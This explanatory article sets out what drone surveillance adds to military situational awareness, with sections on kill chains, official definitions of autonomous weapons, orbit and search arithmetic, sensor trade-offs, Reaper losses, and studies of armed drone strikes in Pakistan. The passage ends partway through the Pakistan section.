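# What drone surveillance adds to military situational awareness, and whether the gains need a human choosing targets

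## What do situational awareness, armed drone and autonomous weapon mean?

Military drones are aircraft that fly with no one on board. Armed forces use them mostly for surveillance. Their cameras and radar send back pictures, which people on the ground use to work out where an enemy is and what it is doing. Some drones also carry missiles or bombs. A smaller group of weapons can search for a target and attack it without any person approving that particular attack. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over these weapons for more than a decade.

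Militaries call the watching that drones do intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information for military use. Commanders want ISR to give them situational awareness, or knowledge of what is in an area, what it means, and what is likely to happen next.

Much of the argument over drones treats seeing, choosing and attacking as one thing. When an officer says drones have reduced mistaken strikes, the reason may be the camera, the analyst who spent six hours studying the footage, or the accuracy of the missile. The distinction matters when someone proposes giving one of those jobs to software.

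### Three levels of awareness

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her 1995 paper, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides awareness into three levels. A person first perceives the things around them, then understands what they mean together, then predicts what they will do in the near future.

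Suppose a drone crew is watching a line of trees beside a farm road, some way behind the enemy's front. Three trucks pull in under the branches. At the first level, the crew perceives how many trucks there are, where they stopped, that one carries a rack of tubes and that men are lifting long crates off another. At the second level, the crew understands that the truck with the tubes is a rocket launcher taking on ammunition. At the third, the crew projects that the launcher will probably fire within ten minutes, most likely at the bridge the crew's brigade is using, and drive away straight afterwards.

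Each level depends on the one below, but getting one right does not guarantee the next. The crew could count the trucks correctly and still mistake irrigation pipe for rockets. A sharper camera would help if the crew could not make out the tubes, but much less if they did not know that farmers there move pipe in the same week every year. The projection about the bridge also depends on knowing where the brigade is, which a camera pointed at the trees cannot show.

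Awareness in this sense belongs to people, and sensors only supply information for it. Similarly, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a program that merges many sensor feeds into one shared picture for commanders does not itself recommend or decide anything, although the picture may well influence what the commanders do.

### The kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the process that leads from noticing something to attacking it. The usual American version has six steps, illustrated here with the same trucks.

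| Step | What happens | In the example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone detects a possible target | The crew notices the trucks pulling in | Information |
| Fix | The crew establishes what it is and exactly where | The crew identifies a launcher and reads off its coordinates | Information |
| Track | The crew keeps its position up to date | The camera follows the launcher when it moves to the next field | Information |
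| Target | Someone with authority decides whether to attack it, and with what | A commander checks for civilians nearby and approves one missile | Decision |
| Engage | A weapon strikes | The missile hits the launcher | Attack |
| Assess | The crew finds out what the attack hit and with what effect | The crew studies the wreck and looks for casualties at the farmhouse | Information |

Four of the six steps produce information, and an unarmed drone can contribute to all four. The other two steps are the decision and the attack.

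The table does make the decision look like a single moment, which it rarely is. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes it as a gradual narrowing. In NATO's slower procedure, the one for targets that planners know about in advance, political leaders first settle which sorts of target may enter the process. Staff officers then look for candidates, study what each one contributes to the enemy, check how good the intelligence is, and review whether each is a lawful military objective. They rank the survivors and put the approved ones on a list. Even then, the unit that carries out the attack must confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. The kill chain is the quick procedure, for targets that turn up or come into view too late for planning, and it squeezes the same checks into less time. (NATO's version has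 a seventh step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing.)

"Selecting a target" can mean the whole process of narrowing down possible targets or only the final step. For autonomous weapons, the step that matters is the final one, the decision to attack a particular person or object. Deciding that rocket launchers in general may be attacked is a separate, earlier decision. So is target nomination, where an analyst or a computer proposes a specific launcher and someone else has to approve it.

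An author writing for the website Just Security divides an attack into even smaller tasks, such as cueing, aiming, timing the shot and homing in. Machines have long done several of these with little controversy. The author notes that the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross have all singled out selecting and engaging targets as the two functions that raise concern.

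### Four kinds of system

The simplest case is an unarmed drone such as the American RQ-4 Global Hawk, which flies very high, can stay up for more than a day, and carries cameras and radar. It can still contribute to an attack, because artillery or a crewed jet can use the coordinates it sends back.

An armed remotely piloted drone carries weapons as well as sensors. A pilot and a sensor operator control the American MQ-9 Reaper from a ground station that may be on another continent. A satellite link carries video to the crew and commands to the aircraft. The aircraft can fire at what its camera shows without waiting for another weapon to arrive, but a person still releases the missile.

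Loitering munitions are weapons that fly over an area until there is something to attack, then destroy themselves in the attack. The operator of the American Switchblade, which a soldier launches from a tube, watches video from the weapon's nose, picks the target and can call off the dive at a late stage.

The Israeli Harpy is also a loitering munition, but it is autonomous. As Sari describes it, the crew launches the weapon into an area they have chosen, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, enemy radars, but not the specific radar to attack.

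The Switchblade and the Harpy show why the labels cause confusion. "Loitering munition" describes how a weapon flies and strikes, while "autonomous" describes whether it selects its own targets. A weapon can be either one without the other, and some autonomous weapons are not drones. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, entered service in 1980. It handles every step from searching for a missile to checking whether it was destroyed, without operator input during the engagement.

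Terminal guidance is a borderline case of an autonomous weapon. An operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch, perhaps after jamming has cut the data link. The software is only carrying out the operator's choice of target. Sari points out that this can easily change, though. If the operator widens the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any vehicle of that type in a search area, the machine has begun to choose which vehicle to attack.

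### Two official definitions

Hepworth and colleagues call the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 the most commonly cited source for a definition of autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they can act without the supervisor's input. The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

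The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the United States classifies weapon autonomy by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by technological sophistication. A very advanced drone that waits for a human command is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even though a crude device can be one.

The newer United Nations wording comes from the final report of a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report covers only lethal systems, meaning those that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in. The philosophers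 Lundgren and Wood quote its central phrases in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The wording is a working description, not treaty law, and the review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The UN text adds identifying to the American definition's selecting and engaging, and it also adds loss of life. Neither addition narrows the definition as much as one might expect. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair explained that the test is what a system is capable of doing. The experts had considered proposals to base the test on a system's purpose or main function, but had not adopted them. Lundgren and Wood object that the test covers too much, because a system built only to destroy equipment can still kill people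 if the debris falls on a town.

The two texts nearly agree on the point most relevant here, which is whether people or the system choose the specific targets. The UN description doesn't cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific targets, such as one particular formation they have identified, much as the US text would count that weapon as semi-autonomous. The UN description does cover a weapon if those people have set only a category of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

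On paper, that settles an argument over what "select" means. Sari recounts that in 2018 Britain told the UN experts that weapons like the Phalanx could detect targets that fitted a controller's parameters, but could not both detect and select a target on their own reasoning. By that standard, hardly anything in service would be autonomous. British doctrine of the time was similarly strict, reserving the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so the defence ministry could state that it had no such weapons. Lundgren and Wood think such a definition is of little use to anyone else. They seem right, because requiring a weapon to reason like an officer excludes machines that already pick out individual targets.

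Their complaint about the broad definitions also has some merit. The American definition covers decades-old missile interceptors and, on their reading, even landmines. Sari would exclude mines, since a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and doesn't choose between targets. The difficulty of identifying targets matters more for what follows. Sari notes that militaries have so far used automated systems mainly against things like incoming missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Telling a rocket crew from farmers carrying pipe is much harder than the narrow problem of matching a radar pulse to a library of known signals, but a weapon built to do either would fall under the same definition.

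### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes where the human stands. The loop is the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. The Reaper works this way. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when an operator monitors a Phalanx. With a human out of the loop, nobody can select or veto targets after the weapon is activated. The Harpy works this way, although its crew decides whether to launch it, where, and against what kind of object.

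These labels describe the human's position but not how well the human can judge. The commander who approves a strike after watching the trucks all morning is in the loop, and so is an officer who has a few seconds to accept or reject a target nominated by a computer. Sari warns that automation can reduce an operator's decision to mere confirmation. The label "on the loop" has a similar weakness, because the usefulness of a veto depends on how much time and information the supervisor has. The three positions are also not the only ones possible. Hepworth and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum, and one weapon may have several modes.

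The same drone video of three trucks, one carrying rocket tubes, could lead to an attack in two ways. In the first, a commander watches the video and approves an attack on the launcher. In the second, the commander has already ordered a weapon to attack any rocket launcher it detects in that district, and software matches the truck with the tubes against a stored profile. A person selects the target in the first case, and software selects it in the second.

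## How does staying overhead for hours improve what an army knows?

Either attack depends on a camera pointing at the right line of trees when the trucks pull in. Crewed aircraft have carried cameras over battlefields since the First World War, but their crews get tired and have to fly home after some hours. Drones remove that limit, and most of what they add to an army's knowledge comes from being able to stay overhead longer.

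### Taking the crew out of the aircraft

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for uncrewed systems, wrote *Robotics on the Battlefield* (2014) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that uncrewed aircraft have more range and persistence than crewed ones, and that commanders can be more daring with them because no crew is at risk.

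Range and persistence are nearly the same advantage, because an aircraft can use its hours in the air either to get somewhere or to stay there. In *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, an article for War on the Rocks, Scharre gives the example of a fighter flying from Guam to Taiwan. The trip takes more than three and a half hours each way, so transit takes up about 90 percent of the eight hours he allows a pilot. By his figures, keeping 16 crewed fighters over Taiwan would take more than 500 aircraft, while fewer than 70 uncrewed ones could do it if each stayed up for 16 hours with refuelling. Doubling the endurance cuts the fleet to about a seventh because the journey takes the same time and every extra hour is spent over Taiwan. Scharre was arguing for a fighter that no air force had, but the same reasoning applies to an aircraft that only carries a camera.

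Early drones had poorer sensors than the best crewed aircraft but made up for it by staying overhead longer. Hilburn (2010) wrote in *The New Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Cockpit* that no drone of the time could match the combined sensors of the crewed U-2 spy plane, but that the stamina of aircrews and a shortage of aircraft kept such planes from watching continuously. The MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, could stay up for 16 to 24 hours. Zenko's *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones* gives a range of 14 to 40 hours for large American drones, depending on their weapons and sensors.

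Drone operators work on the ground, where one shift can hand over to the next while the aircraft keeps flying, but a shortage of operators can still limit surveillance. In *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014), Scharre complained that the US Army sent the operators of its Gray Eagle drones overseas with the aircraft, so it needed about two more operators at home for each one deployed. The Air Force flew its drones from the United States but resisted letting one person control several at once. He thought both services could have had more surveillance without buying more aircraft.

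Scharre's point about daring is clearest when an aircraft goes down. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists American aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in early April. It lost two special operations aircraft in the search and rescue effort that followed, and a rescue helicopter was damaged. A downed Reaper has no crew aboard to rescue.

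### The arithmetic of a constant watch

Even a drone has to land for fuel and maintenance, so several aircraft take turns to keep a continuous watch over one area. Air forces call this watch an "orbit."

Suppose a drone can fly for 20 hours. It takes three hours to reach the area and three to return, which leaves 14 hours on station. Ground crews then need ten hours to prepare it for the next flight. The full cycle lasts 30 hours, and the drone spends 14 of them watching. Dividing 30 by 14 gives 2.14, so a continuous orbit takes three aircraft. In general, the number is

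aircraft needed = (endurance + turnaround) ÷ (endurance − 2 × one-way transit), rounded up.

The table keeps the same transit and turnaround times and changes only the endurance. The figures are illustrative.

| Endurance | Hours on station | Full cycle | Aircraft for one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 | 18 hours | 9 |
| 12 hours | 6 | 22 hours | 4 |
| 20 hours | 14 | 30 hours | 3 |
| 60 hours | 54 | 70 hours | 2 |

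An army would need nine aircraft with eight hours' endurance to do the work of three longer-endurance aircraft. An aircraft with six hours' endurance would have to turn back on arrival, so no number of them could keep watch. Going from 20 hours to 60 saves only one more aircraft, because most of the benefit comes from having endurance well beyond the round-trip flight time. Shortening the trip works just as well, which is how small drones in Ukraine with well under an hour of battery can keep watch when launched from just behind the front.

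The US Air Force's actual figures are close to those in the illustration. In May 2026, Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators that the service was still maintaining 56 round-the-clock orbits worldwide with roughly 135 Reapers, or about 2.4 aircraft per orbit, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). Some of the 135 were presumably in training units or under repair, so the number taking turns on each orbit must have been lower still. Shorter transits or faster turnarounds than those assumed above would account for the difference.

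### The odds of finding something

An orbit is useful when a commander already knows which place to watch. Finding the place is a different job, and the mathematics of it dates from the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman worked on search problems for the US Navy. His formula for a random search, which Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, restates and criticises, is

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

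P is the probability of having found the target, W is the width of the strip of ground the sensor covers as the aircraft moves, v is the aircraft's speed, t is the time spent searching, and A is the area where the target might be. exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

Koopman derived the formula by dividing the aircraft's path into n short pieces. The path has length vt, so the sensor sweeps a total area of Wvt, counting any overlaps twice. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area A, each piece has a chance of Wvt/nA of passing over it. If the pieces also lie independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − Wvt/nA)^n, which approaches exp(−Wvt/A) as n grows. The chance of finding the target is therefore 1 − exp(−Wvt/A).

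An aircraft that searches a strip 2 km wide at 100 km/h sweeps 200 square km an hour. If it searches at random over 1,000 square km, a square about 32 km on a side, Wvt/A is 0.4 after two hours and the chance of having found a stationary target is about 33 percent. The chance rises to 63 percent after five hours and 86 percent after ten. Each hour adds less than the one before because the aircraft spends more and more time over ground it has already covered. A crew flying neat parallel lines could sweep the whole square in five hours, and would be certain to find the target if the sensor never missed anything inside its strip.

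Shubert objected that no aircraft can fly the path Koopman described, because the pieces of the path would be independent only if the aircraft jumped from one part of the area to another. Shubert instead modelled a searcher wandering continuously along a single line, such as a narrow strait. The average time to find the target then grew with the square of the line's length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the wait, whereas under Koopman's formula the wait would only double. But a competent drone crew doesn't wander, so Koopman's formula is best read as a rough guide to a search that is neither perfectly planned nor aimless.

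A drone searching a wide area is unlikely to catch a target that is exposed only briefly. If a rocket launcher comes out of a barn, fires, and is back under cover within ten minutes, the drone sweeps about 33 square km in that time and has around a 3 percent chance of passing over the launcher in the open. Raising that chance to 63 percent would take thirty drones searching at once. An army with three drones would do much better to work out which few barns could hold a launcher and keep a camera on them.

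### Detail against area

Every camera has a limited number of pixels, so what it shows depends on how its operators use them. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) describes the standard equipment for following targets as full-motion video, a telescopic system that usually combines a daylight camera with an infrared one. The crew can zoom in on one person, read off the coordinates, or verbally guide the pilot of another aircraft to the target.

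A high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. If each pixel covers 5 cm of ground, the frame covers 96 by 54 metres, slightly less than a football pitch. At that scale a person is perhaps ten pixels across, and an object the length of a rifle shows up as a line. If the operator zooms out until each pixel covers 50 cm, the frame covers 960 by 540 metres, but a person is only about one pixel across. Operators often compare full-motion video to looking through a drinking straw, and when two men leave a house in opposite directions, the crew has to choose which one to follow.

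Wide-area cameras get around this by combining many image sensors. ARGUS-IS, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed in the late 2000s, merged the output of 368 small sensors into one picture of about 1.8 billion pixels. Each pixel covered 15 cm of ground, so a single frame showed roughly 40 square km, the area of a small city. The camera took about 12 frames a second, which is slower than ordinary video but fast enough to follow a car through traffic. The Air Force later adopted the technology for Gorgon Stare, a wide-area system that Reapers carried over Afghanistan.

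Wide coverage reduces detail. At 15 cm to a pixel, a person seen from above is only three or four pixels wide, so an analyst can see that someone crossed a courtyard but not what they were carrying. ARGUS-IS captured 12 frames a second of 1.8 billion pixels each, or more than 21 billion pixels a second. That was far too much to transmit, so it sent down about 65 small video windows that analysts could place wherever they liked, and stored the rest. Even 65 windows are a lot for people to watch, which is one reason militaries want software to analyze the video.

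Wide-area and full-motion cameras work best together. The wide-area camera can show that a truck has left a compound and turned north, and the full-motion camera can then zoom in to show what is in the back. Neither camera would help the commander much if it arrived an hour after the truck left.

### What only a long watch can show

From several kilometres up, a drone camera rarely shows a face well enough to tell one man from another. A crew knows that the man getting out of a car is the one who got into it an hour ago because somebody kept the camera on the car the whole time.

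A gap in coverage can therefore lose the target. Suppose cloud hides a car travelling at 60 km/h. After one minute it could be anywhere within a kilometre, an area of about three square km. After ten minutes it could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of 314 square km. Roads narrow the possibilities, but they also bring other cars of the same colour. In the earlier example of a drone with 20 hours' endurance, two aircraft could have covered 28 hours out of every 30. The third is worth having because an army would lose track of almost anything that moves during a two-hour gap.

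Continuously recording a wide area also lets analysts work backwards from an attack. When a bomb explodes beside a road, usually nobody was watching the man who buried it, because nobody yet had a reason to. If a wide-area camera was recording, analysts can run the video back from the explosion to the digging, and from the digging to the house where the man's car started out. A full-motion camera could do this only if it happened to be pointing at the right hundred metres of road. The US Army flew a wide-area camera called Constant Hawk over Iraq from 2006 to trace bombings this way. It flew on crewed aircraft, so the method doesn't require a drone, but someone must pay for many hours of flying in which nothing happens.

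The third use of long surveillance is to learn what is normal. Holland Michel describes operations in which drones take turns following one person for an extended period to learn how he spends his day, whom he meets, and whether he is a combatant. Militaries call this his pattern of life. Such work has been routine. Holland Michel cites an official tally of 127,390 surveillance targets for American Predators and Reapers between 2011 and February 2017. The tally doesn't show how many ended in a strike.

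The first time a crew watches the farmhouse near the three trucks, it sees a house with nobody outside. After two weeks of watching, the crew knows that children leave by the back door at half past seven, that a white van comes on Mondays, and that the lights go off by ten. If lights are on at two in the morning and men are in the yard, the crew can tell that something has changed. A commander who wants to strike the launcher can also choose an hour when the children are at school.

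Choosing the hour is safer than deciding from a man's habits that he is a fighter, because it relies on movements the crew has seen. Deciding that he is a fighter requires much more inference, and a crew that has watched him for days may be too sure of it. Two weeks is also too short to learn a farm's yearly routine. The crew could not practically have watched long enough to learn that the irrigation pipe is moved every year, but a neighbour could have told them.

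Searching with a drone mostly helps people perceive what is there, the first of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. Watching the same place for hours or weeks helps them reach the other two, understanding what is there and predicting what it will do next, but only if they remember what they saw.

### Cloud, cover and jamming

Cloud, smoke and dust can block both daylight and infrared cameras. Many large drones also carry radar, which works through cloud. But a radar image may show a truck as only a handful of bright spots, and it won't show who climbs out. A drone can fly above bad weather, but the weather is then between its camera and the ground.

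Roofs, trees and tunnels are a harder problem because waiting doesn't necessarily solve it. If the crew notices a target only half the time, W in Koopman's formula is halved, and the chance of success after five hours falls from 63 percent to 39. For a launcher inside a barn, W is zero, so the drone can't find it by searching and can only stay until the launcher comes out.

Other uncrewed systems can watch a smaller area for longer. Saildrones, small sailing craft that the US Navy has used in the Persian Gulf, run on wind and solar power and can stay at sea for months. But the horizon is only about 8 km away from a camera five metres above the water, compared with roughly 300 km from an aircraft at 7,500 metres. Ground sensors cover less area but work under trees and cloud. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped thousands of listening and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh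 Trail to detect trucks beneath the jungle. Such sensors can detect when something heavy passes, and a drone can then go and look, but the sensors are poor at distinguishing army trucks from civilian ones.

Jamming attacks the data link. A drone that can't transmit may still be filming, but it adds nothing to what the commander knows until it lands. Scharre accepted that high-definition video over satellite links would not survive a war against a capable opponent. His answer was to send less. He showed a still picture of only 12 kilobytes in which a trained operator could tell a tank or a missile launcher from a bus. A telephone modem of the 1990s could send that picture in about two seconds. (Scharre's own figure, two pictures every second, seems to confuse kilobytes with kilobits.)

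He also conceded that pictures like these would not be enough to find and follow individual people, which matters a great deal for pattern-of-life analysis. Jamming might leave an army able to recognise a launcher but unable to learn who lives in the farmhouse, which is the kind of thing long surveillance is best at revealing.

### Aircraft that circle in range of missiles

Air defence crews have more time to aim at a drone that circles one place for hours. The US Air Force bought the Reaper for wars in which the enemy had few weapons that could reach it. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Yemen's Houthi rebels had shot down 17 drones in nine years. The United States lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's update of 5 October 2026.

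That is the latest public count, but it is uncertain. It comes from an August press report that cited three American officials. Nieberg (2026), in *81 US military fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged*, explains that the congressional researchers relied on public sources because the Pentagon did not answer their questions. Iran was still shooting down other American drones in September, so the real Reaper count may well be higher.

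The forty-five Reapers made up about a quarter of the military's Reaper fleet and were priced at $30 million to $50 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans*, reports that the production line has closed and would take two to three years to restart. The Air Force's Reaper fleet had already fallen by more than half since fiscal year 2022, partly because of combat losses and partly because the service had been retiring the aircraft.

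The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, called the Reaper "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war, and the figure of 56 orbits in May suggests that early losses had not yet forced the service to cut its surveillance. The losses therefore don't show that the Reaper failed, but they do expose a condition on Scharre's argument. Removing the crew makes an aircraft easier to risk, but as Scharre noted, commanders' willingness to risk it also depends on what it costs. A commander with a shrinking stock of $50 million drones has reason to keep them well back from the places where information is hardest to get.

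The Air Force therefore wants cheaper aircraft that it can afford to lose. In April it asked companies for ideas for a surveillance drone whose production could be scaled up within months. The drone would have to stay over an area 200 km away for at least four hours, and ideally for 20. Assuming an hour's flight each way and the same ten-hour turnaround as before, each orbit would need four aircraft if they could stay for four hours, or two if they could stay for 20. The cheaper aircraft would save money only if their lower price made up for having to buy more of them.

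A separate programme, the Massed Modular Aircraft, is meant to replace the Reaper. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force plans to buy at least 180 of them, at about $10 million each before adding sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, now the Air Force's chief modernisation officer, told senators in May that sensors drive the Reaper's cost. The new aircraft could fly into danger without the most expensive sensors. An army could then keep a camera over a defended area for longer, but with a less detailed picture from each aircraft. The original schedule called for 20 operational aircraft by fiscal year 2031, and the Air Force secretary has told officials to move faster.

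The Air Force Research Laboratory and DZYNE Technologies adapted the ULTRA drone from a sport glider, whose long wings let it stay up with little power. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Unmanned Long-endurance Tactical Reconnaissance Aircraft (ULTRA)* gives an endurance of more than 80 hours with over 400 pounds of equipment, while DZYNE lists more than 70 hours. Trevithick (2026) reports in *USAF’s New Turbocharged ULTRA Surveillance Drones Are Heading To The Middle East* that a newer turbocharged version gives up some endurance for speed and altitude, and has flown for 60 hours at 25,000 feet.

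The original ULTRA went to the United Arab Emirates for a trial in 2024, and Trevithick found signs that it was flying to Afghanistan and back. Reapers making the same trip had little time left when they got there. In May 2026 the Air Force was planning to send the turbocharged version to the Middle East as well. ULTRA is slow, with a top speed of about 120 knots even in the newer version, and its glider wings don't make it hard to shoot down. It suits places that are far away and lightly defended, such as Afghanistan. Over Iran, its main advantage would be that the Air Force could better afford to lose one.

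## What do armed drones already contribute?

Most military drones carry no weapons. In 2020 Holland Michel counted 95 countries with military drones in service and, leaving out loitering munitions, could confirm armed ones in only 12 of them. A Predator or Reaper crew can watch a target for hours and then fire at it, so it is hard to tell how much of the aircraft's value comes from the camera and how much from the missile.

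### How often they fire

Most flights by armed drones end without a shot. The table gives Holland Michel's figures for American and British aircraft.

| Aircraft and period | Flights | Attacks | Per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Predators and Reapers, before 2014 | 42,986 | at least 1,588 weapons released | 3.7 |
| US Predators and Reapers, 2014–2016 | 35,653 | 6,217 weapons released | 17.4 |
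| British Reapers over Iraq and Syria, October 2014–December 2018 | 2,423 | 398 strikes | 16.4 |
| British jets over Iraq and Syria, same period | 2,979 | strikes on 1,238 flights | 41.6 |

The American rows count weapons and the British rows count strikes, so they allow only a rough comparison. A crew can also attack several times on one flight, so the share of drone flights with any shooting at all is probably lower than the last column suggests. (Holland Michel gives 43.1 percent for the British jets, which doesn't match the numbers he cites.)

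Before 2014, American crews released about one weapon for every 27 flights. The rate rose almost fivefold once the United States went to war with Islamic State (ISIS), probably because the group held towns and moved its fighters around in vehicles, which gave crews more to shoot at. Strikes also depend on permission. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Revealed* (2015) reported that British Reapers had fired at least 102 missiles in 301 missions over Iraq. Crews whose Reapers crossed into Syria could see equally well there but only watched, because Parliament had not authorised strikes in Syria.

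Over Syria and Afghanistan in 2015 and 2016, American jets released weapons on about half their missions, and Predator and Reaper drones released only about 13 percent of the weapons the Air Force used. Jets fire more often partly because they tend to take off after someone has found them a target.

The drones did far more watching than shooting. Their crews watched more than two targets per flight on average. The official tally lists 127,390 surveillance targets from 2011 to early 2017. Even if crews had released all 7,805 American weapons in the table during that period, that would be only one for every 16 targets. But the tally measures effort, since it counts a target the same whether crews found a rocket launcher or an empty barn.

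### Marking targets for other aircraft

Weapon counts also leave out the attacks that drone crews make possible for others. Many surveillance drones carry a laser next to the camera. The crew points the beam at a truck, for example, and the light scatters off it. A jet then drops a bomb with a light sensor in its nose, and the bomb steers towards the bright spot. The laser pulses in a set code so that the bomb ignores any other beam. American crews call this "buddy lasing". They usually have to hold the spot on the truck until the bomb lands, so the bomb's accuracy depends on them.

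American Predators first marked targets with lasers for other aircraft on a large scale in Afghanistan in November 2001. Holland Michel found an Air Force tally of more than 1,660 cases between January 2010 and February 2017, and he estimates that there have been thousands since 2001. The method lets a cheap, light aircraft direct a heavy weapon. The largest American laser-guided bomb weighs 5,000 pounds, while the largest that any American drone carries weighs 500. A helicopter can also fire from behind a line of trees at a target its crew cannot see.

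On 12 December 2017, one British Reaper drone supported seven attacks by coalition jets near Abu Kamal, on the Syria-Iraq border, and made three missile attacks of its own. A count of the Reaper's own strikes would leave out the seven attacks it supported. The British defence ministry has refused to publish how many attacks its drones have assisted.

France provides a clearer case, because its Reapers in the Sahel carried no weapons until early 2020. In October 2018, a French Reaper crew was looking for militants who had attacked police officers at a gold mine in Burkina Faso. The crew found a convoy of more than 15 motorcycles, watched it until they were satisfied that the riders were militants, and passed its position to two Mirage jets, which killed more than 12 people. In an operation in Niger that December, the Reaper's crew coordinated all the aircraft and soldiers taking part and directed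 their fire. Both accounts come from the French military, as does the identification of the dead as militants. They still show that the crew of an unarmed drone can find targets and direct strikes when jets or helicopters are close by.

According to official Turkish figures for four months of the 2018 campaign in Afrin, in northern Syria, Turkey's armed TB2 drones killed 449 people with their own weapons and found the targets for strikes by crewed aircraft that killed 680.

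### What changes when the watcher is armed

The French method depends on having another aircraft near enough to strike in time. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, the political scientists Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) point out that the crew of an unarmed drone has to request fire from someone else, which gives the target more time to escape. Their source was an American drone pilot.

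Suppose a drone crew finds a target vehicle and the nearest jet is 150 km away, flying at 900 km/h. The jet needs ten minutes to arrive, and the crew needs perhaps five more to guide its pilot to the vehicle. A Reaper crew already watching the vehicle might hit it within two minutes. If targets stay in view for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to vanish at any moment, the chance that one is still there after t minutes is exp(−t/20). That is 90 percent after the Reaper's two minutes and 47 percent after the jet's 15.

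These figures are illustrative, and real delays can be much longer. Holland Michel cites an Australian defence study that modelled an attack in which the strike came 54 minutes after a radar first detected the target. An air force could also shorten the delay by keeping a jet overhead, but the jet would need refuelling and its pilot would need relief.

The comparison also assumes that a commander has already approved the strike. If approval takes an hour, arming the drone cuts the total from 75 minutes to 62, which helps much less. Johnston and Sarbahi list the working hours of officials who had to authorise certain strikes as one cause of delayed attacks in Pakistan. An armed drone removes the handover between two aircraft, but someone still has to approve the strike. A person released the weapon in all the campaigns behind these figures and the studies that follow, including those in Afghanistan,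 Pakistan, the Sahel and the Middle East.

Having a weapon on the same aircraft also makes waiting more useful. In February 2025 a British Reaper crew tracked a man in the Aleppo area whom British intelligence had identified as a member of ISIS. According to the British government's *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2025), the crew kept watching until he was alone and on foot, then killed him with a Hellfire missile. The crew of an unarmed drone could also have waited, but if he was alone for only ten minutes, a jet 15 minutes away would have arrived too late unless they had called it before they knew when he would be alone.

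Extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision, since crews sometimes misjudge whom they are watching even after hours. A crew with missiles can also act on a target that appears suddenly. Holland Michel describes a Predator crew in Fallujah in November 2004 that marked a suspected insurgent command post for a Navy or Marine F/A-18. Both of the jet's bombs failed, and the Predator crew fired its two Hellfire missiles at people running from the building. Without missiles, the crew could only have let those people go or followed them, and following them might have revealed more about who they were.

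### Did it weaken armed groups in Pakistan?

Researchers have studied the effects of armed drones most closely in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border. The United States had almost no forces on the ground there and used drones to hunt members of al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network. In the data Johnston and Sarbahi used, strikes rose from five in 2007 to 122 in 2010.

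A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Americans struck most often in places and periods that were already violent. Johnston and Sarbahi therefore compared the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week, from January 2007 to September 2011, which gave them 1,729 district-weeks. Their basic model is

attacks = a + b × strikes + h + e

Here a is a separate constant for each district, which absorbs lasting differences such as terrain, and h is a separate constant for each week, which absorbs anything that affects all seven districts at once, such as heavy snow or a religious festival. The coefficient b is the change in attacks associated with one more strike, and e is the variation left unexplained.

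The districts averaged 0.88 terrorist attacks a week, mostly against civilians. Johnston and Sarbahi estimate 0.68 for weeks with a drone strike, which is 23 percent fewer. They also report a fall of about five percentage points, but that figure is the model's coefficient b, calculated from attacks adjusted for population. In the same model, one strike reduced the number of people killed or injured from 2.77 a week to 1.73, though they think this probably overstates the effect.

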